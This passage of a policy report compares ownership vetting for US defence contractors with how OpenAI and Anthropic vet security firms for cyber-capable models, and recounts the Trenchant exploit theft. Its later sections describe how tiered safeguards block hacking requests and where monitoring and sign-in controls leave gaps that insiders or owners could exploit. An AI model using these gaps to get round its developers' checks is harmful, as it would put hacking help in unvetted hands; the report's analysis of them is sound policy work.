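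GAO found signs that DCSA struggles to keep track of who owns companies. In its 2024 guidance to staff, DCSA listed FOCI companies that had gone more than 18 months without a review among its main risks. Industry representatives told GAO that DCSA can take a year to approve changes to a company's details in its database, including changes of ownership, and that a company can submit only one change at a time. If so, DCSA's official record of who owns a company could be a year out of date even when the company has reported promptly.

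Breaches of a signed agreement are harder to study. Companies under FOCI agreements must report them every year, but the reports go to DCSA, not the public. The cases that GAO identified in 2005 are a different kind of failure, because no agreement limited the foreign party. The public evidence therefore cannot show how often foreign owners break their agreements, and the absence of a famous scandal is weak evidence that they keep them.

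### Peter Williams and the Trenchant exploits

A theft at an American-owned company shows more clearly what ownership checks don't cover. L3Harris, a US defence contractor, formed its Trenchant unit from two Australian firms it bought in 2018. Trenchant develops hacking tools for the US government and its allies, including zero-day exploits, which attack flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about.

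Peter Williams, an Australian, had worked for his country's signals intelligence agency before joining one of the two firms in 2016. According to Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*, which draws on court records, he opened an email account under the name John Taylor in April 2022 and wrote to Operation Zero, a Russian company that buys and resells exploits. He sold it a first tool for about $240,000 in cryptocurrency, with further payments due if the tool kept working.

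Over the next three years Williams sold eight components under contracts worth up to $4 million, of which he received about $1.3 million. Trenchant kept its code on a network with no internet connection. Williams copied the tools from that network to a portable drive, moved them to a personal computer, removed anything that identified him or the company, and sent them to the buyer. Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* reports that he had "super user" access, which let him see all the network's activity and logs.

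In October 2024, the month Williams became Trenchant's general manager, the FBI told the company that a foreign broker had some of its code. Trenchant began an internal inquiry and had Williams oversee the person conducting it. The inquiry found no breach of the secure network, except that a former employee had improperly connected to the internet from an isolated device. The company dismissed one of Williams's subordinates, and prosecutors said that Williams stood by while this man took the blame.

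The FBI ran its own investigation. In June 2025 Williams agreed to sell another tool for $500,000, and he sent the code days before meeting FBI agents on 2 July. He told them how an insider could most easily have taken the code, and his description matched what he had done. On 6 August the agents showed him his contracts and payment records, and he confessed.

Prosecutors charged Williams with two counts of theft of trade secrets, each with a maximum sentence of ten years. He pleaded guilty on 29 October 2025 (Justice Department, *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*). On 24 February 2026 Judge Loren AliKhan sentenced him to 87 months in prison and three years of supervised release (Justice Department, *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*). Prosecutors had asked for nine years. He also had to forfeit $1.3 million and pay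 the same amount in restitution, and a later judgment added $10 million for L3Harris and Trenchant, as Zero Day reported.

Officials put the company's loss at $35 million, a figure that Williams had given the FBI as the value of only two of the tools. The harm to other people is harder to establish. The Treasury Department sanctioned Operation Zero, which it said had resold the stolen tools to at least one unauthorized user, according to MeriTalk. *L3Harris faces scrutiny over lapses in downstream due diligence* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026) reported that Russian spies and Chinese criminals had used an iPhone hacking kit that L3Harris had probably designed. Two former L3Harris employees said that Trenchant had built at least part of it, according to Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026). The link between the kit and Williams is an inference, because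 prosecutors have identified the stolen tools only by number.

### Was this a failure of company clearance?

A senior FBI official described Williams's employer as a "U.S. cleared defense contractor". That probably refers to L3Harris, and it does not settle whether Trenchant had its own facility clearance. If it did, its senior management official would have needed a personal clearance, which normally requires US citizenship. Williams, Trenchant's general manager, was in the United States on a work visa, so either Trenchant had no separate clearance or someone else was its senior management official.

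Williams's lawyer told the court that the tools were unclassified commercial products that Trenchant could sell without government permission. The charges are consistent with the tools being unclassified, since Williams pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets and not to mishandling classified information. The NISPOM rule exists to protect classified information, so the case is weak evidence about how well the programme does this. It is much better evidence that a company can work for intelligence agencies while some of its most dangerous products fall outside the programme's protection.

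Ownership checks would not have helped, because Trenchant's parent was American and there was no foreign shareholder to exclude from the board. If Trenchant had filed its own SF 328, it would have had to declare a foreign manager, which might have drawn attention to Williams. But an American manager with the same access and financial motive could have copied the same files.

Two ordinary precautions might have made a difference: Trenchant could have required a second person to approve any copying from the secure network, and it could have given the inquiry, at almost no cost, to someone outside Williams's chain of command. Cleared companies must have an insider threat programme, but in six of GAO's 12 focus groups DCSA staff said that many of these programmes were not working properly. One staff member had asked a company of five people about its programme and was told, "we look at each other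 and that's it".

### What ownership controls can stop

Suppose the foreign group behind Firm A wants an exploit that one of the firm's testers wrote for a classified contract. Without an agreement, the group could keep replacing directors until they appointed a chief executive who would hand the exploit over. Under an SSA, it would have to get past the outside directors and the security officer, and several people would have a duty to report the attempt. A threat to sell the firm or cut its funding would carry less weight with people who did not owe their jobs to the group.

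Ownership controls can also make it somewhat harder to recruit insiders. An owner that runs the payroll knows which testers are badly paid, and one that reads the email may know which are unhappy. A foreign government without that information would have to find a willing employee another way, as Operation Zero did by advertising high prices and waiting for someone to respond.

The controls do little against an employee who approaches a buyer on his own initiative, and almost nothing against a hacker. Firm A could have a fully independent board and still lose its client reports through an unpatched server. A foreign government that cannot gain access through ownership may hack the company instead. It could then get the secret despite the agreement, though with more effort and some risk of discovery.

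### Why success is hard to measure

Researchers cannot measure how well clearance works by comparing cleared companies with similar uncleared ones, because a company without a clearance cannot do classified work. The closest comparison group is foreign-owned companies with limited clearances, since their foreign ownership stays unmitigated. But these clearances are exceptional and narrow, so a low rate of leaks among these companies would prove little.

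Failures are also hard to count. Someone who copies a file leaves the original in place, so the company may never notice. Trenchant learned that it had lost code only when the FBI told it, 30 months after Williams's first contact with the broker. Even after a theft is discovered, much of the detail can stay secret. In the Williams case, the court sealed the statements in which the company and the intelligence agencies described the harm.

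Some of the programme's successes leave no record either. An agency may never sponsor a company because it expects trouble over the owners, and a foreign investor who doesn't want proxy holders may invest elsewhere. These decisions could be the programme's greatest benefit, but some may also exclude harmless companies that the government would have been glad to hire.

DCSA could check whether companies under SSAs have more violations per review than American-owned companies of similar size, although GAO found that the agency's database makes this sort of analysis laborious. DCSA also planned 800 to 1,200 remote reviews in fiscal year 2026, at facilities that do not hold classified material on site. If it chose these facilities at random, it could check a year later whether they had fewer faults than those it had not reviewed. This would still measure compliance, but it would be better evidence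 than the agency has now.

The lack of such evidence has already made it harder for DCSA to get more resources. In 2023 the agency said it could oversee only 25 to 30% of cleared industry as required with the resources it had, and proposed three levels of extra investment. The largest would have added more than 400 field staff. Two years later, the Department of Defense office that received the proposal told GAO that it had adopted none of the options, partly because it lacked the data to justify them.

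## Ownership checks for companies without classified contracts

Foreign owners may want unclassified information from a defence contractor, such as repair records for military vehicles or the layout of a payroll network. Under the NISPOM rule, DCSA has no reason to ask who owns a contractor that handles only unclassified information.

In 2019 Congress decided that defense contractors should face ownership checks even if they never handle classified information, and the Department of Defense has since been working on rules that would extend FOCI review to them. These rules are the closest precedent for checking who owns a company before letting it use an unclassified but dangerous AI model.

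### What Congress asked for

Section 847 of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2020, which became law in December 2019, covers companies that have, or are seeking, a Department of Defense contract or subcontract worth more than $5 million. It requires the department to make these companies disclose to DCSA their beneficial owners and whether they are under FOCI. "Beneficial owner" is a term from securities law for anyone who has or shares the power to vote or sell a share, even if the share is registered in someone else's name.

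The House and Senate negotiators gave their reasons in a statement reproduced in Wifcon's *Mitigating Risks Related to Foreign Ownership, Control, or Influence*. They feared that Russia, China and their proxies were trying to get sensitive defence information through contractors and subcontractors. They wanted procurement officials to know more about all potential contractors, cleared and uncleared.

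Congress also wanted ownership to affect who wins contracts. Before awarding a contract, a contracting officer, who signs for the government, must find the company "responsible", meaning roughly that it is fit to do the work. Section 847, set out in the U.S. Code's *Modernization of acquisition processes to ensure integrity of industrial base*, calls for policies under which FOCI alone may be enough to find a company not responsible. The law also bars the department from making the ownership data public but lets other government agencies see it.

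Section 819 of the following year's act added periodic examinations of whether companies were complying and gave the department until 1 July 2021 to revise its procurement regulations. The department published its proposed revision on 7 May 2026, almost five years after that deadline.

### The 2024 instruction

The Department of Defense's *Mitigating Risks Related to Foreign Ownership, Control, or Influence* (2024), also known as DoD Instruction 5205.87, took effect in May 2024 and sets out how department staff should conduct the reviews. Holland & Knight (2025), a law firm, advised clients in April 2025 that the instruction was not yet enforceable and that reviews would take place contract by contract.

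The procedure starts while companies are still competing for the work:

1. The office buying the work evaluates the proposals and tells DCSA which companies are still under consideration.
2. DCSA checks that each company's ownership information is complete. If it reviewed the company in the past 12 months and the owners haven't changed, it sends the buying office the earlier review.
3. Otherwise, DCSA has 25 working days to report any risks and propose what to do about them. It can conclude that the risk is acceptable, that certain measures would reduce it enough, or that no measures would.
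4. A designated official on the buying side decides. If the official finds that the risk cannot be mitigated, the department may not award, amend or extend the contract.
5. If measures would work, the company and the contracting officer agree on them before the award, and the company has 90 days to put them in place.

DCSA then reviews the company every year. It ends the measures when the company's covered contracts finish or when a change of ownership removes the foreign influence.

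DCSA has less authority here than over clearances, because it advises and the buying office decides. This makes some sense, since the buying office knows what data the contractor will see and how much harm losing that data would do. But the office also wants the work done on time, so it has a motive to accept a risk that DCSA would not.

The instruction also changes the definition of FOCI. The NISPOM definition, which refers to classified information and classified contracts, still applies to companies that have a clearance or are applying for one. Any other company is under FOCI if a foreign interest has the power to direct its affairs in a way that may endanger national security or compromise "sensitive data, systems, or processes", or has influence that could harm its ability to perform the contract.

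Officials must also count the contracts they refuse or terminate each year because of FOCI. Those numbers go to the department's intelligence and security office, and the instruction does not require anyone to publish them. The figures would still be useful, since little is known about how often ownership checks change a decision.

### Who the proposed rule would cover

The department needs contract clauses to bind companies, and in May 2026 it proposed them as an amendment to its procurement regulations (DFARS Case 2021-D011). This is the proposal about owners' contact details that could help officials question the investors in Firm A's venture fund. The rule would apply to contractors, and to subcontractors at any tier, with contracts or subcontracts worth more than $5 million. The department estimates that it could affect about 38,000 companies, several times as many as DCSA now clears.

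Purchases of commercial products and services are exempt unless a "designated senior DoD official" finds that the contract could put national security or sensitive data, systems or processes at risk. The department has not yet said who this official will be. Under the 2024 instruction, the heads of its component organizations would decide, so the Army and the Navy could treat similar purchases differently.

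Suppose Firm A never gets its classified contract but bids $6 million to test the networks of several military hospitals. Because it sells similar tests to banks, its work would probably be exempt as a commercial service, and normally nobody would review its owners. But section 847 lists cybersecurity as an example of what can make a contract sensitive, so the official could decide to apply the rule anyway. If the contract were worth $4 million, the rule would not cover Firm A at all, even though its testers might learn just as much about the hospitals' weaknesses.

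A dollar threshold is easy to apply and keeps small suppliers out of the system, but it is a poor measure of how much damage a foreign owner could do.

### What companies would have to disclose and accept

A company would file SF 328 through DCSA's online system, along with supporting documents and its beneficial owners' contact details. By submitting a bid, it would certify that this information was current, accurate and complete.

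One passage of the draft requires contact details for foreign beneficial owners, but another requires them for every beneficial owner. The law firm Covington presumes that the department meant only the foreign owners.

The draft defines a foreign interest by nationality, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does, so Firm A's holding company is not a foreign interest. The investment group behind it is, and the group's control through the holding company would still count because the draft covers both direct and indirect power.

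Before awarding a contract worth more than $5 million, the contracting officer would have to check that the company was listed as "eligible" in DCSA's system. The officer would have to check again before modifying the contract or using an option to extend it. A company whose FOCI posed a risk could still win the contract if it agreed at the time of award to put the government's mitigation measures in place within 90 days.

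The draft does not specify what those measures would be. Covington points out that cleared companies can predict roughly which agreement they will face, while companies under the new rule could not. The 2024 instruction takes its definition of mitigation measures from ISOO's directive for the clearance system, which suggests the same range of options, from board resolutions to proxy agreements. But it would be odd to make a firm hand its votes to proxy holders for a two-year database maintenance contract.

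If its ownership changed during the contract, the company would have to file an updated SF 328. If it concluded that the change might put it or one of its subcontractors under FOCI, it would have three business days to report the owner's name and other relevant information. If DCSA then told the company that there was a risk, it would have ten business days to start a plan and confirm that it would comply, and again 90 days to finish the work.

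### Leverage without a secret to protect

A company could refuse all this and lose only its business with the department. The department notes in its proposal that the statutes behind the rule impose no criminal or civil penalties, though lying on SF 328 would still be a crime. If Firm A's foreign group didn't want outside directors, it could give up the hospital contract and keep running the firm as before, with the banks as customers.

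The system therefore works only on companies that want the department's money enough to name their investors. A shipbuilder that sells only to the department would have little choice. A software company that earns 2% of its revenue from the military might decide that disclosure was not worth the trouble, and the department would lose a supplier it wanted. This may be one reason Congress exempted most commercial purchases.

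The department opposes a blanket exemption for commercial purchases, arguing that the risk depends on who owns the company and "not necessarily what is being procured". If so, a foreign-controlled company could be just as much of a concern without a government contract. But a procurement rule cannot cover that company, because the government has no payment to withhold from it.

An AI developer would withhold its product from a customer, whereas the department withholds payment from a supplier. That could be strong leverage over a security company that needs the model to compete. But the developer would not have DCSA's access to counterintelligence information, which the 2024 instruction allows reviewers to use.

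### Industry's objections

The most detailed objections come from CODSIA (2026), a council of eight trade associations whose members include defence manufacturers, software companies and engineering firms. It submitted its comments on 6 July 2026, the deadline. CODSIA accepts that the department should be able to see who owns companies doing sensitive unclassified work. Its members would have to comply with the rule, so it has an interest in narrowing it, but several of its complaints concern real gaps in the draft.

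The draft does not define "sensitive data, systems, or processes". Covington also raises this problem and contrasts the draft with the clearance system, where officials protect a more clearly defined set of information. Classified documents carry markings, and an agency has decided that each one needs protection. Without anything comparable, two officials could disagree about whether the same cloud storage contract was sensitive. CODSIA wants definitions, published criteria for lifting the commercial exemption, early notice to bidders and a way to challenge inconsistent decisions. Law360's *DOD Urged To Clarify Foreign Owner Rule For Contract Bidders* reports that government contract lawyers also found the exemption unclear.

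CODSIA also fears that officials will treat a foreign owner as a reason to buy from someone else. It asks the department to state that lawful foreign ownership does not disqualify a company, and to leave sensitive judgments to DCSA. The draft allows mitigation, and it does not implement the part of section 847 under which FOCI alone can make a company "not responsible". Still, a contracting officer with two similar bids might prefer the one without a mitigation plan and would not have to record that reason.

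Delay is a bigger worry. The 25-day limit on DCSA's review appears in the 2024 instruction but not in the proposed rule, so a bidder would have no contractual right to a timely answer. DCSA already completes far fewer inspections than its guidelines call for, and CODSIA cites GAO's findings that DCSA's online system is slow and often down. CODSIA proposes that awards and extensions go ahead if the company filed its papers on time and DCSA has not found a risk that cannot be mitigated. This makes sense for a contractor already doing the work, and it resembles the way DCSA can leave a clearance in force while a company negotiates over a new foreign owner. It is harder to defend for a new bidder, because a slow review would let in a company that the review was meant to stop.

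CODSIA argues that ten business days is too short for companies to responsibly design changes to investors' rights, and that 90 days may be too short to negotiate a security control agreement or proxy arrangement. Leonardo DRS's experience in the clearance system supports this, since it operated under an interim proxy agreement for about four years before signing the final one. But the interim agreement covered that period, and CODSIA itself suggests interim measures as part of a more flexible timetable.

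CODSIA has two further objections about information that companies don't control:

- **Subcontractors.** A main contractor would have to make sure that its larger subcontractors kept their eligible status. It cannot see their ownership filings or tell their investors what to do. CODSIA wants it to be able to rely in good faith on what subcontractors report, unless it knows the information is wrong.
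- **Investors.** Shares in public companies change hands every day, so a company cannot track the nationality of every shareholder. Contact details for European investors may also raise questions under EU privacy law. CODSIA asks for examples covering venture funds, board observers and layered holding companies.

The second request matters for a company like Firm A because its managers would have to certify that their information was complete while knowing that the venture fund would not name its investors. The draft does not specify how much effort they would have to make before signing.

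CODSIA also asks for a pilot before the department applies the rule widely. A pilot could test DCSA's review times and the commercial exemption on a limited set of contracts.

### No final rule yet

The federal government's comment site lists 36 comments on the proposal. The department has not published a reply. Agencies normally respond to comments in the notice that accompanies a final rule, which has not appeared. Covington expected a final rule before the end of 2026. Bradley's *Unclassified Defense Contractors*, an undated law firm guide written after comments closed on 6 July 2026, describes the proposal as "not yet final" and notes that its effective date and its treatment of existing contracts are still undecided.

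The proposed clauses bind no one until a final rule takes effect, so the precedent consists of a statute, an internal procedure and a draft rule. There is no public record of how many risky owners the reviews would find or how many harmless companies they would drive away.

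## How AI developers vet companies that want cyber access

An AI developer can put conditions in its customer contracts without waiting for a statute or a final rule. OpenAI and Anthropic do this when they choose which firms get privileged AI access for security work. They ask firms a good deal about their work and account security, but much less about their owners.

### From checking a person to checking a company

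In April 2025, OpenAI introduced Verified Organization, an early check that unlocked some of its advanced models and was not specific to cybersecurity. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025), an applicant needed government-issued identification from a country OpenAI supports, and each document could verify only one organization every 90 days. OpenAI also used Persona, an identity-checking company, to screen new accounts against more than 100 sanctions and warning lists.

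This check ties an account to a real person and stops one passport holder from verifying many organizations quickly, but it gives OpenAI very little information about the organization itself. An employee of Firm A could pass it without mentioning the holding company.

In February 2026 OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, a pilot for security professionals. The program started with automated identity checks, and in April OpenAI added tiers for people willing to do more to show that they were legitimate defenders (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*). OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. The first participants it named included security researchers, software security groups and large companies (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI launches Trusted Access for Cyber with major names*).

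OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, a guide for business customers, sets out the steps:

1. The company fills in an application form.
2. Persona emails the company's contact to complete a "Know Your Business" check.
3. OpenAI carries out its own eligibility and suitability checks.
4. If it approves the company, OpenAI specifies which tier and models the company may use.
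5. The company's administrator turns on access for approved users or projects.

OpenAI assesses applicants on their identity, risk, intended use and ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. The last criterion could favour a well-known firm over an obscure one that is just as honest. Buying other OpenAI services does not guarantee approval.

### Whether OpenAI asks about owners

In August 2026 OpenAI's application form had four parts: the organization's identity, its contact person, its relationship with OpenAI and its intended use of the models. None of the headings mentions ownership, so a question about owners would have to come under the organization's identity. After submitting the form, the applicant had to show a government ID and give basic business information.

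OpenAI has since renamed the form *Request Daybreak Access*. Its first question is whether the applicant is a government entity or is supporting one. Applicants must also be willing to answer further questions before and after they get access, so OpenAI can ask about their owners at any time.

The Know Your Business check is the step most likely to cover ownership. Banks use such checks partly to find out who ultimately owns a business customer, but OpenAI's guide does not list what Persona collects. If Persona looked for indirect interests of 25% or more, a common threshold in banking, it could find the foreign group's 33% interest in Firm A but would not look for the venture fund's 8%.

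### The participant terms

A customer firm also had to accept an addendum to its contract with OpenAI. In the August 2026 version, the firm warrants that its answers on the form are "true and correct in all respects" and promises to report material changes. Giving false information, or failing to report in writing that any answer is out of date, is a material breach of the contract. The person who submits the form promises only that the answers are correct to the best of their knowledge after proper inquiry.

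The duty to report changes covers only the information on the form. Suppose a foreign group bought Firm A's holding company after OpenAI had approved Firm A. If OpenAI had never asked about owners, the purchase might not change any of Firm A's answers, and the firm would have nothing to report.

The firm may use the models only for legitimate, defensive and authorized security work by its own staff. OpenAI prohibits unauthorized access, credential theft and other common forms of hacking. It allows the firm to analyze malware and plan simulated attacks, as long as the work does not target live systems without permission or cause real harm. The same clause prohibits helping "any sanctioned entities or identified malicious cyber actors". This could apply to an owner on a sanctions list, but most foreign investors are not on one.

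Another clause covers accounts and API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use the model. Only staff with a valid need may have access, and the firm may not share its credentials with third parties or sell them access to the models without OpenAI's written consent. The firm must immediately report any suspected misuse and is responsible for everything done with its credentials. For example, Firm A would be responsible if an administrator at its holding company logged in as one of the testers.

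A clause lets OpenAI take any action it considers necessary, "in its sole discretion", to protect its services or business. OpenAI can suspend or end a firm's access without a refund, demand more documents or impose new conditions. The clause does not provide for an appeal. This discretion allows OpenAI to act quickly when it suspects an attack, but a security firm could lose a tool in the middle of a client's project because of a mistake.

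The firm must also cover OpenAI's costs if a third party wins a claim over use of the firm's credentials that broke the addendum. The usual limits on the firm's liability do not apply, so a company of 60 people could owe more than it is worth because of one employee's actions. This gives an established firm a strong reason to supervise its staff, but it does little to deter a front company with no assets, which could close instead of paying.

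OpenAI adds further terms for Government Trusted Access for Cyber, a separate tier for defensive work that supports an approved government mission or protects infrastructure the government has validated. Contractors can use it, but only for that work, so Firm A could not use it to test a bank's network. Nobody may use it for offensive operations.

### Anthropic's two routes and the merged programme

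In April 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gives selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) puts the first group at roughly 50 partners and announces about 150 more, in over 15 countries. The new partners had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before using the model.

A successful attack on any of the partners' software could be catastrophic. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The scale of potential harm was a sensible basis for deciding who needed the model first, but a small testing firm like Firm A would have had little chance of joining.

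Security professionals outside Glasswing could apply to the Cyber Verification Program, which relaxed the safeguards on Anthropic's less specialized models. Anthropic merged this programme with Glasswing in October 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. The combined programme has three tiers, with existing Glasswing members moving to the highest. Anthropic selected the roughly 200 Glasswing partners, whereas OpenAI's "hundreds of teams" was a target. Neither figure shows how strict the vetting is, because that also depends on how many applicants each company refuses.

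The two companies' tiers are similar:

| Tier | Work it is meant for | Who can apply | Security conditions for organizations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Defensive work, such as malware analysis and incident response | Organizations and individuals | Access limited to approved users and projects |
| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Penetration testing, simulated attacks and exploit development | Organizations | Separate approval, stronger verification and a single company sign-in |
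| Defense Access (Anthropic) | Defensive work, such as malware analysis and incident response | Organizations and individuals | Multi-factor sign-in and weekly replacement of API keys, with stricter rules from 15 December 2026 |
| Red Team Access (Anthropic) | Penetration testing, simulated attacks and exploit development | Organizations, up to 75 users | Phishing-resistant sign-in, company-controlled devices, limits on outbound network traffic and background checks |
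| Specialized Access (Anthropic) | Testing of critical systems, such as power grids | Organizations, up to 25 users | The Red Team conditions, a single company sign-in and managed devices with malware protection |

A customer's access tier strongly affects how much hacking help it can get from the model. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 ten multistage hacking challenges, with five attempts at each. For a user outside the programme, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 attempts at some point and the model completed the other four. With Red Team Access, they blocked none and the model completed 34. An unsuitable customer in the Red Team tier would therefore gain a capable hacking assistant, though Anthropic still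 blocks some requests there, such as those to deploy ransomware.

### What Anthropic asks a testing firm to prove

Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a guide for applicants, a penetration testing firm that wants Red Team Access needs one of these in its own name:

- authority to assign the public identifiers for software flaws, known as CVE numbers;
- full membership of FIRST, an international forum of security teams;
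- a recent credit for finding a flaw with a CVE number;
- a recognized testing accreditation, such as CREST.

A smaller firm without any of these can qualify with a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services and at least two testers with offensive security certifications. It must also supply a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry, and warns that a screenshot or a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

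These requirements should exclude most impostors who have just set up a company. They are less effective against a patient impostor, such as a foreign intelligence service, which could register a company, hire two certified testers and do some honest work for a year. Anthropic also relies on the firm's own account of its security controls, including background checks on staff.

Anthropic asks an organization for its legal name, address and registration number, and does not list owners among the details to prepare. Ownership could still affect its decision, because the October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* includes, among the reasons for refusing an applicant, the risk that someone could divert the capabilities or compel the firm to give access. Anthropic is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because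 those customers might repurpose what they receive. A facility clearance might therefore count against a contractor whose only clients are intelligence agencies.

### Anthropic's ownership rule

Anthropic has an ownership rule for all customers, not only those who want cyber access. It does not offer its services in some countries, including China, but companies from those countries had been getting access through subsidiaries elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to organizations whose ownership subjects them to control from those countries, wherever they operate. This includes any organization more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those countries.

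Anthropic argued that authoritarian governments can legally force such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever the people running them prefer. It also feared that the companies would use Claude's answers to train competing models. The second reason is partly commercial, although Anthropic also presents it as a national security matter.

According to The Decoder, an Anthropic executive expected the rule to drive some customers to competitors and reduce global revenue by low hundreds of millions of dollars. The rule also covers customers who use Claude through a cloud provider, which closes an obvious way around it.

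Anthropic did not explain in its announcement how it applies the 50% test to a chain of companies. Firm A would pass if Anthropic multiplied the percentages, and fail if Anthropic looked for a majority at each level, as the Affiliates Rule does. The choice may not matter much, because the broader wording about control would cover Firm A either way.

Anthropic would first have to find out about the group, which Firm A's registration number would not reveal. An honest firm that knew the rule would not seek access, and a famous firm would be easy to identify, but Firm A is not famous and might not read the terms closely.

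### Monitoring in place of inspection

DCSA typically visits a cleared company to inspect it once every few years. An AI developer can monitor its customers more closely and do so remotely, because their requests go through a model it controls. Automated safeguards can block a request immediately or flag it for later review. If the developer keeps the requests and answers, its staff can also review months of use after learning of a possible theft. Such records would have been useful at Trenchant, which learned of its losses late.

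Many business customers ask for zero data retention, under which the developer does not store their requests or the model's answers. Security testers have good reason to want this, because stored requests could describe unfixed weaknesses in a client's network.

Anthropic originally excluded these customers, and its earlier application form, *Cyber Use Case*, directed them to a sales representative. Anthropic now requires data retention for the programme, but organizations that already have an exemption for its most advanced models can get an exception for work on their own systems. It is also preparing a service, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, that would let eligible organizations keep the data in cloud storage they control.

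Anthropic also requires, by default, that people can review what its automated systems flag. Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers models from several developers, does not yet support such reviews, so the only customers who can use the programme there are those with a retention exemption, whose activity Anthropic can see least.

OpenAI handles data retention separately from Daybreak approval. Under its guide, a customer that wants zero data retention must request it for the particular account. By default, customers can connect their software to GPT-6 Cyber, a specialized model, only from approved network addresses. Those with zero data retention generally also need an arrangement called Private Safety Processing.

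Monitoring has two gaps that storing more logs would not fix. A request to break into a hospital's server may look the same whether or not the hospital hired the tester. Anthropic requires in-house testing teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but the request itself may contain no proof of that approval. Logs also don't record what happens after the model answers, so the AI developer will not see a tester email a working exploit to the company's foreign owner.

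### Putting Firm A through the forms

Firm A needs OpenAI's Red tier because it does penetration testing. It can describe its work truthfully, and its staff can pass the identity checks. Its main difficulty is that it works for clients, while OpenAI restricts Daybreak to internal work and excludes "externally offered security services", which is a fair description of Firm A's business. OpenAI also allows Daybreak customers to test systems they do not own if they have explicit permission, which seems to suit Firm A.

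Client work belongs in OpenAI's partner programme, which lets a security firm's trained staff operate the model while its customers receive only the results. OpenAI's *Become a Daybreak partner* is a form for registering interest in a future phase of that programme, and submitting it guarantees nothing. In the meantime, Firm A could use Daybreak to test its own network. It could perhaps also use the government tier for its agency contract, if that work qualified as defensive.

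Firm A would probably do better with Anthropic. A 60-person testing firm should have at least one of the required credentials, and all its staff would fit within the 75-user limit, even though Anthropic counts every administrator as a user. After joining, Firm A would need separate approval to offer a "managed service" to clients. It would have to explain who operates the model and what clients receive, and name a company officer to take responsibility. Its own staff would have to review the work before clients saw it, and clients could not use the model themselves.

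Anthropic's ownership rule would not exclude Firm A if a British investment company held the stake instead of the foreign group. If the group were Chinese, the rule should exclude Firm A, provided that Anthropic identified the group as the owner behind two American companies. Under OpenAI's August 2026 addendum, the group's nationality alone would not exclude Firm A, but a reviewer who learned the group's nationality could still refuse the application.

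Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's published requirements deal directly with the holding company's control of Firm A's sign-in system. OpenAI makes Red customers use single sign-on, which lets employees reach all their work accounts through one company login. This lets a firm cut off a departing employee everywhere at once, but at Firm A it would also let the holding company's administrators decide who could log in to the model. Anthropic's phishing-resistant sign-in would stop an outsider with a stolen password, but an administrator might be able to register a new security key for a tester's account. Firm A could truthfully attest to every control on Anthropic's Red Team list without preventing this.

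## The US government's part in choosing AI customers

Even if Firm A met every requirement on OpenAI's or Anthropic's forms, federal officials might help decide whether it could use the strongest models. Until June 2026, the developers chose the customers for those models themselves. That summer, officials set up a voluntary procedure for choosing them jointly with the developers, used an export control that led Anthropic to shut off two models, and then approved a list of organizations that could regain access to one of them. In August, officials finished a framework for later decisions but did not publish it.

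### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, about two months after Anthropic revealed the hacking abilities of its Mythos model. The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to set up two things. One was a classified process for testing how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency uses it to decide which models are "covered frontier models", the ones capable enough for the order to apply. The other was a voluntary framework through which a developer could:

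- ask the government whether a model it is developing is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to select the trusted partners that get early access.

The 30 days end before the first outside customers get the model, not just before the public does, as Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* explains. Officials can therefore study a model before anyone on the partner list has used it. According to A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*, earlier drafts reportedly allowed 90 days, and the cut was a compromise between officials concerned with national security and officials opposed to regulation.

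Early access under the order is meant to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The order does not give criteria for choosing partners, and Latham & Watkins noted that officials had yet to develop them. There is a hint in another passage, which directs Homeland Security to help operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. Firm A tests the networks of such organizations but is not an operator itself. The order doesn't settle whether a contractor like Firm A could be a trusted partner, and it doesn't mention who owns the partners.

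Two clauses limit the order's legal force. Under the first, the section on frontier models cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for AI models. Under the second, the order creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a firm left off the partner list could not rely on the order in court. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) warned early on that the review period and the trusted partner tier could still become expectations that companies would have to meet in practice.

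### The June restriction on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used a different power. Anthropic had just released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a weaker version meant for the general public. On 12 June, the department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tell one company confidentially that it needs a licence for a particular export. According to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic needed an individual licence before sharing either model with any foreign national anywhere in the world, including foreign nationals on its own staff in the United States.

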